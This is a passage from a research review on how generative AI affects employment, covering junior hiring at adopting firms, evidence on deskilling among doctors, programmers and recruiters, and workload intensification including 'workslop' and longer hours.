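The data are therefore consistent with employers having cut no jobs because of AI, or as many as the time savings allowed. A similar analysis of the government's annual occupation statistics was also inconclusive. Its margin of error would have to shrink by more than half to rule out the possibility that employers turned all the time savings into job cuts.

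The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If use rose at least 10% more steeply with exposure, the Budget Lab comparison would narrowly rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen found a much flatter relationship across 22 groups of occupations, which would make the finding of no effect even less informative, but the groups are too broad to settle the question. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results. The narrow margin between 0.36 and 0.39 therefore deserves little weight, but the upper limit would have to be far lower before anyone could say that AI had not replaced workers.

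### Junior jobs at firms that recruit AI specialists

Few researchers have data on which firms buy AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, inferred adoption from job advertisements. They searched almost 200 million US postings for terms such as "large language model" and used an AI model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. Of about 281,000 firms, 10,433 were adopters, and these averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms.

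In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data from online professional profiles, junior employment followed the same path from 2015 to 2022 at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell at the adopters by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. The result was similar when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which controls for anything that affected the whole firm. The decline came from reduced hiring, and juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

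Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, but few firms had advertised for AI specialists before then, and about 400 a month did so for the first time during 2024. Because the main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, much of the early decline must have happened at firms that had not yet advertised. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, since not hiring someone now is cheaper than dismissing them later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. But the early decline would also appear if the firms that later adopted AI were already cutting junior jobs for another reason.

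Hosseini and Lichtinger's analysis by date of adoption is more convincing. It lines firms up by the quarter in which they first advertised for an AI specialist. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that quarter, started falling about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. They also found no evidence that interest rates affected junior workers at adopting firms differently. But a firm chooses when to advertise for an AI specialist, and may do so as part of a wider reorganisation, whereas GitHub's review dates were already fixed.

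The content of the remaining junior jobs seems to have changed as well. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior staff but not in those for senior staff, though the difference is only marginally significant. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) examined 9.4 million US postings without knowing which employers used AI. From the third quarter of 2023, the tasks in the average advertisement became less exposed to AI. Firms advertising fewer jobs of the exposed kinds accounted for 52% of that shift. Rewritten tasks in comparable jobs, which a count of employees would miss, accounted for 39%.

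### Firms that grow after adopting AI

Other researchers find that firms that adopt AI expand. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in a paper for Ramp's research arm, found that employment at firms buying AI grew by 10% in the two years after adoption, as SIEPR reports. The firms that spent most on AI per employee accounted for the growth. Liu and Webber (2026), at the Federal Reserve, found no evidence that adoption had reduced firms' job postings. Babina and colleagues (2024), whose work Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise, found that US firms investing in AI in the 2010s, before ChatGPT, also grew faster in sales and employment.

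Firms that grow after adopting AI do not necessarily grow because of it. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, future Copilot buyers were already growing about five percentage points a year faster than other firms before they could buy it. If that gap had persisted for two years, it would have produced a difference of about 10% without any effect from AI. Growing companies can also afford to spend more on AI, which could explain why the heaviest spenders grew most.

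AI could still have caused some of the growth, by letting a firm take on more software projects or win business from rivals.

In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey described by SIEPR, 80% of executives said that AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's data reported any effect on employment, and as many of them reported gains as losses.

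### Why the findings differ

"Adoption" means quite different things in these studies. For Raymond and Dillon, it means buying Copilot licences, usually for most of the technical staff. In the Danish data, it means workers say their employer encourages them to use chatbots. For Hosseini and Lichtinger, it means advertising for a specialist, and in the Ramp study it means spending money on AI.

The comparison groups also differ. Large companies generally block software they have not approved, so programmers at firms without Copilot probably had little access to anything similar at work. In Denmark, two in five workers used chatbots even where the employer did nothing. The gap in AI use between adopters and other firms was therefore much smaller there, and any difference in jobs would be smaller too.

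The kind of work also matters, because Copilot did much of what junior programmers were hired to do, whereas a chatbot takes over less of a teacher's or an accountant's job. The Danish estimates for software developers alone are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the Copilot result. Studies of hiring also detect changes sooner than studies of headcount, as Copilot's first year illustrates.

Baird and colleagues (2026) found a positive association between Copilot adoption and entry-level hiring, as Meng and Chen note. But where review dates determined when firms bought Copilot, junior hiring in coding fell. Selection probably explains the difference, since firms that bought Copilot were already expanding. The comparison based on review dates deserves more weight because it accounts for this, although its estimates are imprecise.

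These firm-level results cannot simply be scaled up to the whole economy. A graduate whom one adopter turns down may find a programming job at a smaller company or move into a related field such as infrastructure engineering, in which case adopters' hiring would fall by more than total hiring. But if adopters take customers from firms that then shrink, the total effect could be worse than the adopters' figures suggest.

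AI tools have also changed since the data ended. The Danish records stop in December 2024, Hosseini and Lichtinger's in March 2025 and Raymond and Dillon's in June 2025. The Copilot that Raymond and Dillon studied mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Anthropic launched the enterprise version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025, and Cursor, a competing coding tool, followed in October. The Ramp study appeared in June 2026, but a firm with two years of results by then must have adopted AI by about mid-2024, before agents were in wide use. Salesforce's figures for its support team concern agents, but they cover only one employer.

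Raymond and Dillon think that agents could replace more of the work that junior engineers do and start to affect experienced engineers. They also think junior hiring could recover, because managers may have cut it when they expected more from the tools than they got, or may find in a few years that they have too few people to promote. Suppliers sell new AI products through the same regular contract reviews, so researchers with access to the sales records could repeat the Copilot comparison for firms that buy agents.

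## Loss of skill among workers who use AI

Firms that hire fewer juniors may run short of experienced people in a few years. The staff they keep could also get worse at working without AI if they use it every day. There is much less evidence on this loss of skill than on hiring, and most of it comes from doctors, students and volunteers in short experiments.

### Three meanings of deskilling

People use the word "deskilling" in three senses. Workers' skills may decline because a tool does what they used to practise. An employer may redesign a job so that it needs less skill, even if the workers' own abilities have not declined. And newcomers may never acquire a skill, because AI does the simple tasks on which their predecessors learned it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper for European transplant doctors, mentions "never-skilling" as a risk for clinicians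 who rely on AI too early.

To show that using AI has reduced workers' skills, researchers have to test them without it, both before they start using it and after they have used it for a while. They also need to test a similar group who never got the tool, because performance changes for many other reasons. A drop in output when the tool breaks proves little, because people are slower without a good tool even if they work as fast as they did before they had it.

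Testing workers' ability would miss job redesign. To detect it, researchers can track how many hours workers spend writing and how many they spend checking, what qualifications the employer asks for, and what the job pays. Newcomers have no earlier ability to measure against, so researchers have to compare beginners who trained with AI to beginners who trained without it, and test both groups without AI, preferably months after training.

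### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of declining ability comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Hospitals now use software that marks suspicious spots on the live video. This software uses image recognition rather than generative AI, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

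Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Zhou (2025) describes the design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Once the centres had the tool, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed these 1,443 examinations.

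The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and sex.

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that anything else that changed that winter could explain the result, including the season and the kinds of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, up from 795.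 Busier doctors may be more tired or hurried. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Some of the objections are weaker than they look. The change in patients between the two periods should have raised the detection rate, because the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and doctors find adenomas more often in men. The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection that this fall was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed about the same, so the doctors were probably missing mostly smaller growths.

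The study can't easily show that skills faded through disuse, because the doctors were still getting plenty of practice. They did only 18% fewer unassisted examinations in the three months after the tool arrived than in the three months before. Osmani doubted that someone with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill so quickly, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. Earlier research on eye movements fits this explanation. Doctors using the software moved their eyes over the picture less, as if waiting for the software to point something out, and they may have kept doing so when it was off. A bad habit leads to the same missed growths as a lost skill, but it should be easier to correct.

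In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the findings more favourably. They argued that doctors with a reliable tool shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills lapse. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next. They added that if doctors in the many trials showing that AI improves detection had become worse without the tool, those trials would exaggerate its benefit.

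### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which the national registry records without waiting for laboratory results.

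| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. The Polish study estimated that the odds were 31% lower. The Norwegian data seem to rule out a fall that large, but not a smaller one, and the two studies measured slightly different things. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the difference is not a dispute between rival research groups.

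Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from one day to the next, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so the effect may fade once the tool is gone. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the software, since they found no more with it than without it, and so were unlikely to lose skill by using it.

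The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they should have been improving anyway, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline, and that the best performers improved. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the difference rested on 31 cancers against 16,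 and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the software would hardly have affected whether a doctor saw them. They attributed the difference to differences between the patients. That is plausible, but it weakens their own finding that skill did not decline, since differences between patients could have affected that result too.

One study has found a decline and two have not. The Polish researchers compared their result with aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which pilots mostly kept their manual skills and got worse at keeping track of the situation and diagnosing faults. If office work follows the same pattern, people who let AI draft their reports will still be able to write a good sentence but may get slower to notice that the argument is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on experienced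 office workers.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of comparing people who already differed, because researchers decide who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

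The programmers with AI scored 17% lower, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grade points, and they did not finish significantly faster. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) described them as mostly junior. They were beginners only at Trio, as experienced workers are with any new software their employer adopts.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found that times and scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. People who had it do everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who kept asking it to fix errors took the longest, 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, 24%. Each average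 covers only a few people, because the 26 people fell into six patterns. Participants also chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have learned more with any approach. Shen did this work in a programme run by Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no obvious interest in this result.

The same pattern appears in education. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the experiments, and the table lists the most relevant results. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much scores vary between people.

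| Participants | Help from AI | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school pupils, maths | Chatbot with no restrictions | 17% lower |
| The same trial, another group | Chatbot that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Assistant during practice | About 0.42 SD lower |
| 120 people studying with or without a chatbot | Chatbot with no restrictions | 11 points lower after 45 days |
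| 211 people, supervised test | Assistant during study | 0.27 SD higher, mostly lasting a week |

In the school trial, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot did 48% better than the others in practice, while they had access to it. Those scores alone would have made it look like a great success. Pupils who got hints did 127% better in practice, so the safer version also helped more at that stage.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports the trials with 1,222 people, suggests that motivation suffers as well. In one trial, people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with AI and some without. After losing access to the AI, those who had used it solved fewer problems and skipped more than the others. Some people who could not do fractions may have entered the AI group because they could use AI to answer the screening questions, but a second experiment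 dealt with that problem.

Other results are more reassuring. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), prior AI use did no detectable harm once the assistant was gone, and less educated participants kept a modest part of their gain. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not. That 11% gap is weak evidence of lost skill, because the people who asked for help may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

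Few of these experiments tested anyone more than a few weeks later, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill. Nearly all of the experiments also involved people learning something new. They are good evidence that letting AI produce the answers hinders learning, but they provide little evidence about whether an accountant with twenty years of practice would lose skill.

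### From producing to checking

Job redesign happens when an employer or client has AI produce the first version of the work and asks a person to check it. Harry Braverman argued long before generative AI that managers deliberately strip skill out of jobs, but jobs can also lose skill without anyone planning it.

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters insisted they made the hiring decisions, and formally they did. But AI often wrote the job description, the interview questions and the scoring sheet, and then summarised the interview. One recruiter had AI write the questions for technical jobs she did not understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". A recruitment director described a team that used an AI-written scoring sheet without noticing that item seven did not belong on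 it.

Surati and colleagues found that the loss of skill was most severe among junior recruiters. One with a year's experience said she was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because she always wanted to be able to do her job without it. Other recruiters had learned from ChatGPT. One with 15 years' experience had used it to write spreadsheet formulas and explain why they failed, and could now write some of them herself.

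These are people's own impressions, and nobody tested their skills. The researchers contacted 560 people to recruit most of their 22 interviewees, and they worded their question to make deskilling easier to admit. That wording was probably sensible, since people are reluctant to say they rely on AI, but it may also have drawn out some minor doubts. The interviews are better evidence of how the work has changed than of how much skill anyone has lost.

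In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) reports that clients now use AI themselves for routine writing and then hire freelancers to correct the result, for less than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers build their skills mostly through paid jobs, so those who mostly correct AI text get less practice at writing. Rajpal draws on interviews that are still under way and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

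Translation went through the same change earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies moved translators from writing to "post-editing", or correcting the machine's draft, and paid them a lower rate for it. Yet fixing a fluent draft with the wrong meaning can take more care than translating from scratch, because the translator has to distrust sentences that read well. A senior engineer in South Korea made the same point about software, saying that AI has made code easy to write but that it is still hard to verify.

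Checking AI's work therefore probably doesn't always need less skill, even when it pays less. Some clients may pay less because they assume the AI did the hard part. Rajpal cites an experiment in which people paid less for work done with AI even when its quality was the same. If that is why freelancers earn less, better training would not solve the problem. To find out whether checking needs less skill, researchers would have to test whether less skilled people can do it just as well, which the interviews can't show.

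### Practice that newcomers no longer get

The people best placed to check AI's work learned the job before AI could do it. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) asked how these workers' successors will learn. In South Korea in March 2026, they interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates about to enter the profession.

The seniors said that AI let them do work they used to give to juniors, such as small fixes, first attempts at finding a bug, and documentation. One, a start-up founder, had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and saw no effect on output. He asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" (roughly $70 a month). He also said that who would become the next senior was a serious question and that nobody had a solution.

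Junior engineers get slightly better with each small bug they fix. They have to read unfamiliar code, guess at the cause, try something, see it fail and hear from a senior engineer why it failed. After a few hundred fixes, they can recognise a bad design. The students in the study used AI for most of their coursework, and one said that, having seen only good examples, "I don't know what not to do." A senior engineer independently described seniority as knowing how work should not be done.

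Seniors stop training juniors by delegating work to them because AI can make it quicker to do the work themselves. Suppose that a fix takes a senior two hours alone, while a junior needs a whole day, plus an hour of the senior's time for explaining and reviewing. Without AI, delegating the fix saves the senior an hour. If AI lets the senior do it in half an hour, delegating takes the senior half an hour longer, even if the junior's time isn't counted. Every senior with a deadline then has a reason not to pass on the work, even though no one has decided to stop training juniors.

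Part of the loss falls on other firms, which makes it worse. An employer that pays for the extra training time may see the engineer leave for a competitor, so each firm would prefer that others do the training. Employers had this problem before AI, but juniors' useful work used to cover much of the cost of training them. Firms that adopt AI are also hiring fewer juniors, so fewer people get the chance to be trained.

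By contrast, an engineer at a large electronics company said that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI as an extra. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect beginners at large companies, whereas a start-up gives work to whoever can do it fastest. This is only a guess, because it rests on comparing one engineer with a few others. The researchers also found their interviewees through their own networks, and none of the eight newcomers had started a career, so the study has no direct evidence from juniors in software jobs.

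Some of the seniors were optimistic about people who have built things with AI since childhood. Calculators offer a precedent, as Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that they improved pupils' mathematical skills. But pupils using a calculator still had to work out which sum to do, whereas a coding agent can take on the whole problem. An employer that stops training people now is betting that AI will also become reliable at checking work, in which case many of the lost skills may not be worth much.

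### Call-centre novices who kept their gains

The strongest evidence that AI can teach workers comes from the call centre described earlier, where an assistant raised productivity by 15%. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used data on 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company and its subcontractors. The assistant read the agent's chat with the customer and suggested what to write next. The agent could edit or ignore the suggestion and remained responsible for the conversation.

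Novices gained the most from the assistant. Those with two months' experience did as well with it as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. In their chats, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. This suggests that the assistant, which was trained on past conversations, spread the best agents' habits to the others.

Outages of the AI assistant showed how well agents worked without it. During these outages, agents were still more productive than before they had the assistant. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer, and larger still for those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that the agents had learned from the assistant, because if they had merely been copying its suggestions, their productivity should have fallen back to its old level.

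Agents improve with time whether or not they have AI, so ordinary experience on the job could account for part of that gain. Experience less easily explains why agents who followed the suggestions more closely kept more of the gain, though the keenest learners may also have been the most willing to take advice. Outages are short, so they can't show what would remain after a year without the tool. Still, the study followed thousands of workers in a real workplace, and the outages provided a natural test of their skill, so it is better evidence about working life than a half-hour experiment.

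The study's results were less encouraging for the best agents, who followed the suggestions more over time even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. They contributed fewer ideas of their own, but it is not clear that they lost any ability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the software will therefore have less to learn from.

The call-centre agents probably learned, when many of the programmers did not, because the tool still left them decisions to make. An agent decides whether a suggestion suits the customer, sends a reply and finds out within a minute whether it worked, dozens of times a day with similar problems. A programmer who asks for a finished solution can submit it without making any decision about it. In the colonoscopy studies, the software takes over the searching, which is the skill in question.

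### What managers can change

If this explanation is right, managers have considerable influence over whether staff gain or lose skills. But most of the evidence for particular measures comes from schools and laboratories, and hardly any comes from employers.

Doctors most often recommend regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule it, either in routine work or in simulations. Nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves skill, and the Polish results are discouraging. Doctors there still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived, far more than any training schedule would offer, yet their detection rate fell. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the software, switching it off may not help, and the doctors would need to practise searching systematically.

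Practice without AI can also lead doctors to miss adenomas. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, a difference of about eight patients in every 100. If doctors set aside one examination in ten for practice, they would miss adenomas in just under one more patient per 100. Practice on simulations would avoid this. At hospitals like Zhou's, where a three-month trial found no benefit from the software, practice without it would not reduce detection.

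Better evidence supports setting up AI to explain and give hints instead of answers. The school trial compared the two directly, using the same underlying model with different instructions, and an employer could give its own chatbot similar instructions. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and coached them, and their skills improved by 0.98 SD, a very large effect. But new employees, unlike students, may have customers waiting, and if the employer's chatbot gives only hints, they can get the answer from a personal account on their phone. Hints are therefore likely to work only where the employer also allows time to learn.

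Of the choices that affect workers' skills, the one managers make most often is how much time to allow for checking AI output, and they usually don't think of it as a decision about skill. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to work as fast as they could. The programmers who generated code and then made sure they understood it took 23% longer than those who delegated everything, and scored more than twice as high. A manager who bases targets on the fastest users leaves no time for that extra step. One student in the Korean study had presented AI-generated material at an internship without understanding or checking it, for lack of time. No experiment has varied deadlines at a workplace and measured what people learned, so the size of this effect is unknown.

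Managers can also reserve some simple work for beginners, as the electronics company in Korea seems to do in effect. In the example above, that means paying for an extra half hour of a senior worker's time on every fix. The cost is certain and immediate, but no study has yet measured the benefit.

Employers could at least find out whether their staff are losing skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The dashboards that KPMG and others have built for their staff can't show a loss of skill, because they record how much people use AI but not what they can do without it.

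## Workload, hours and pay when AI is introduced

Many workers finish tasks sooner with AI, but some end up busier. Work intensification means a job demands more effort per hour or spreads into time that used to be free. Researchers disagree about how common it is, partly because some measure hours while others ask workers how busy they feel.

### How saving time can make a job harder

Suppose an AI assistant cuts the time a marketing employee needs for a report from four hours to two. A manager can fill the two free hours by raising the target, as in the support-team example, but the hours can also fill up without a manager's decision. The employee can use AI to draft the charts and web page that used to go to a designer and a developer. This is quicker than waiting for them, so the employee gradually takes on parts of other people's jobs.

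The work that remains can also be harder. If half of a support agent's requests take 10 minutes and half take 40, the agent can handle 2.4 an hour. Once a chatbot answers the easy half, the agent can handle only 1.5 an hour. If the manager keeps the old target, the agent can no longer meet it. The agent also loses the easy requests that offered a rest between angry customers.

Checking a fluent AI draft can be more tiring than writing one, because writing includes routine stretches that let the writer relax a little. If the employee skips the checking to save time, whoever receives the draft has to do it. Employees can also start a task with a short prompt, so work fits into gaps that were once too short for it, such as the minutes before a meeting.

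### Eight months at a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied generative AI use at a US technology company with about 200 employees and published early results in Harvard Business Review in 2026. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the office two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed more than 40 people in engineering, design, operations and other departments. The company gave employees broad access to generative AI, and they often did extra work that no one had asked them to do.

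Ye said in an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school that people took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening when an idea came to them. They also did several things at once, such as running AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

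The extra effort then became the standard. If an employee produces 10% more in a quarter by working through lunch, and the manager plans the next quarter around that output, the employee has to keep working through lunch to meet expectations. Ye warned that constant switching and shorter recovery could impair judgement over time and increase errors, and that employers may struggle to tell a real productivity gain from an unsustainable pace.

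Ye was most surprised that people described the same work in two ways. While they were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. Looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. A worker may therefore tell a survey that AI helps with a task and still be more tired at the end of the week.

The researchers watched people at work as well as asking them about it, which makes this better evidence than most surveys. But they studied one small technology firm, whose staff may be unusually ambitious, and had no similar firm without AI for comparison. They also relied on people's recollections of what they did before AI. Ye and Ranganathan recommend short pauses before big decisions, grouping non-urgent updates to avoid constant interruptions, and protected time for talking to colleagues. They have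 not reported testing whether any of this reduces the strain.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Software workers have complained most about checking AI-generated code. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), one said reviewing AI code with subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch. Another found reviewing and debugging such code "more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch". Some also said managers responded to the apparent gains with shorter deadlines. Others in the study said AI had made their work easier, so the answers show how the strain arises but not how common it is.

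Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain mathematically how a tool can shorten the average task and still lengthen the backlog. They treat a team as a single queue in which tasks arrive at random. When one person handles the queue, the average wait before a task gets attention is

*W* = *λq* ÷ 2(1 − *λm*)

where *λ* is the number of tasks arriving per minute, *m* is the average time a task takes and *q* is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives very long tasks a great deal of weight. This makes sense, since one task that takes three hours holds up everything behind it.

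Suppose a task arrives every 40 minutes on average and always takes 30 minutes by hand. The average wait is 45 minutes. With AI, checking a draft takes 10 minutes, but one draft in ten contains an error that the checker misses and that later takes 150 minutes to fix. The average time per task falls from 30 minutes to 25, but the average wait nearly doubles, to 88 minutes.

The person in this example is busy for 63% of the day, down from 75%. But the work now alternates between quiet stretches and sudden pile-ups, and a manager who looks only at the average time per task will think everything has improved. The outcome depends heavily on how long a missed error takes to fix. If it took 60 minutes instead of 150, the average wait would fall to 12 minutes and AI would be a great help.

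Bartolucci and Vivo also show that it is rational for overloaded people to check less, because each minute spent on one draft delays every other task. More errors then slip through and have to be fixed later. Their paper contains no workplace data, and it treats a whole team as one queue, which ignores differences in seniority. In practice, often only a few senior people can judge the output, so the backlog probably falls on them.

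Workers also spend time making AI text look human-written. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes someone who had moved from manual work into administration and edits AI-written reports before sending them. This person removes filler, changes unfamiliar words and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues will see a human behind the text. One reason is that others start to expect perfection from people who always appear perfect.

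### "Workslop"

When people send AI-written work without checking it, the recipient has to do the checking. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated content that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They had surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in August and September. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had received workslop in the previous month and said that each instance took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. More than half said it annoyed them, and about half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability.

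The researchers estimate that workslop costs $186 a month, and more than $9 million a year for a large organisation. For a company of 10,000, the second figure roughly matches the first only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million). News reports that give $186 as the average cost across all employees therefore overstate that average.

The figures also include time that employees would have lost to colleagues' poor work even if no one had used AI. Liebscher said in AB magazine, a publication for accountants, that each instance took about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If so, AI is responsible for about a sixth of the two hours, and the annual cost to the company of 10,000 falls from about $9 million to about $1.5 million. Employees still have to deal with the full two hours, but recovering most of that time would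 require better work from colleagues, whether or not they use AI.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. Its summary of the survey attributes workslop to leadership problems and offers the company's platform as the answer. The numbers could still be right, but they rest on people's memory of how long they spent on work that irritated them, and people may well exaggerate that time.

The research paper *Workslop* gives somewhat fuller results from a representative survey of 962 full-time desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. The results are so close to the first set that the two samples may overlap. Averaged over all desk workers, the loss is about 1.3 hours a month, or 0.75% of working time. That would cancel roughly a third of the 2.2% of hours that generative AI saves US workers. The share cancelled is probably lower,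 since desk workers are likely to save more time than the average worker.

In the same survey, 52.7% admitted sending at least some workslop. In the earlier results, 18% of AI users admitted sending content described more bluntly as unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. People were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, worked for an organisation that encouraged its use, or felt unable to admit problems at work. These are correlations, but they suggest that pressure to use AI produces some of the poor work that colleagues then have to repair. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of how software developers discuss AI slop, also lists AI that employers impose on staff among its themes.

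In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Nearly two thirds of those who answered this question said that the sender should read and check the work first. About 19% complained that colleagues' use of AI shifted effort on to the recipient. One said that a colleague had used AI to summarise a document they had written, then asked them whether the summary was correct.

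The question was open-ended, so the 19% includes only people who raised the complaint unprompted, and the share who have experienced the problem could be much higher. Some respondents blamed their employer. One said that everyone puts their work through AI, including the respondent, "because they tell me to". Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short note to each piece of work, saying what AI contributed, what the sender checked and what is still uncertain. The note would help the recipient, but writing it would use some of the time that AI saved.

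Most of this evidence comes from offices and software teams. In the 2025 survey, workers in technology, health care and professional services reported the most workslop. Health care staff complained that patients sent them long AI-written reports that diagnosed illnesses from fitness-tracker data without a sound medical basis. Employers can set rules for their own staff, but not for patients and customers.

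### Do people work longer hours?

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim about hours. The study excludes the technology sector and uses the American Time Use Survey, in which about 11,200 people a year describe the previous day in 15-minute blocks. To score each occupation's exposure to AI, the researchers had an AI model compare the occupation's tasks with the texts of important AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working hours rose by 3.75 in highly exposed occupations (at the 75th percentile) relative to less exposed ones (at the 25th). People in highly exposed occupations also had less leisure.

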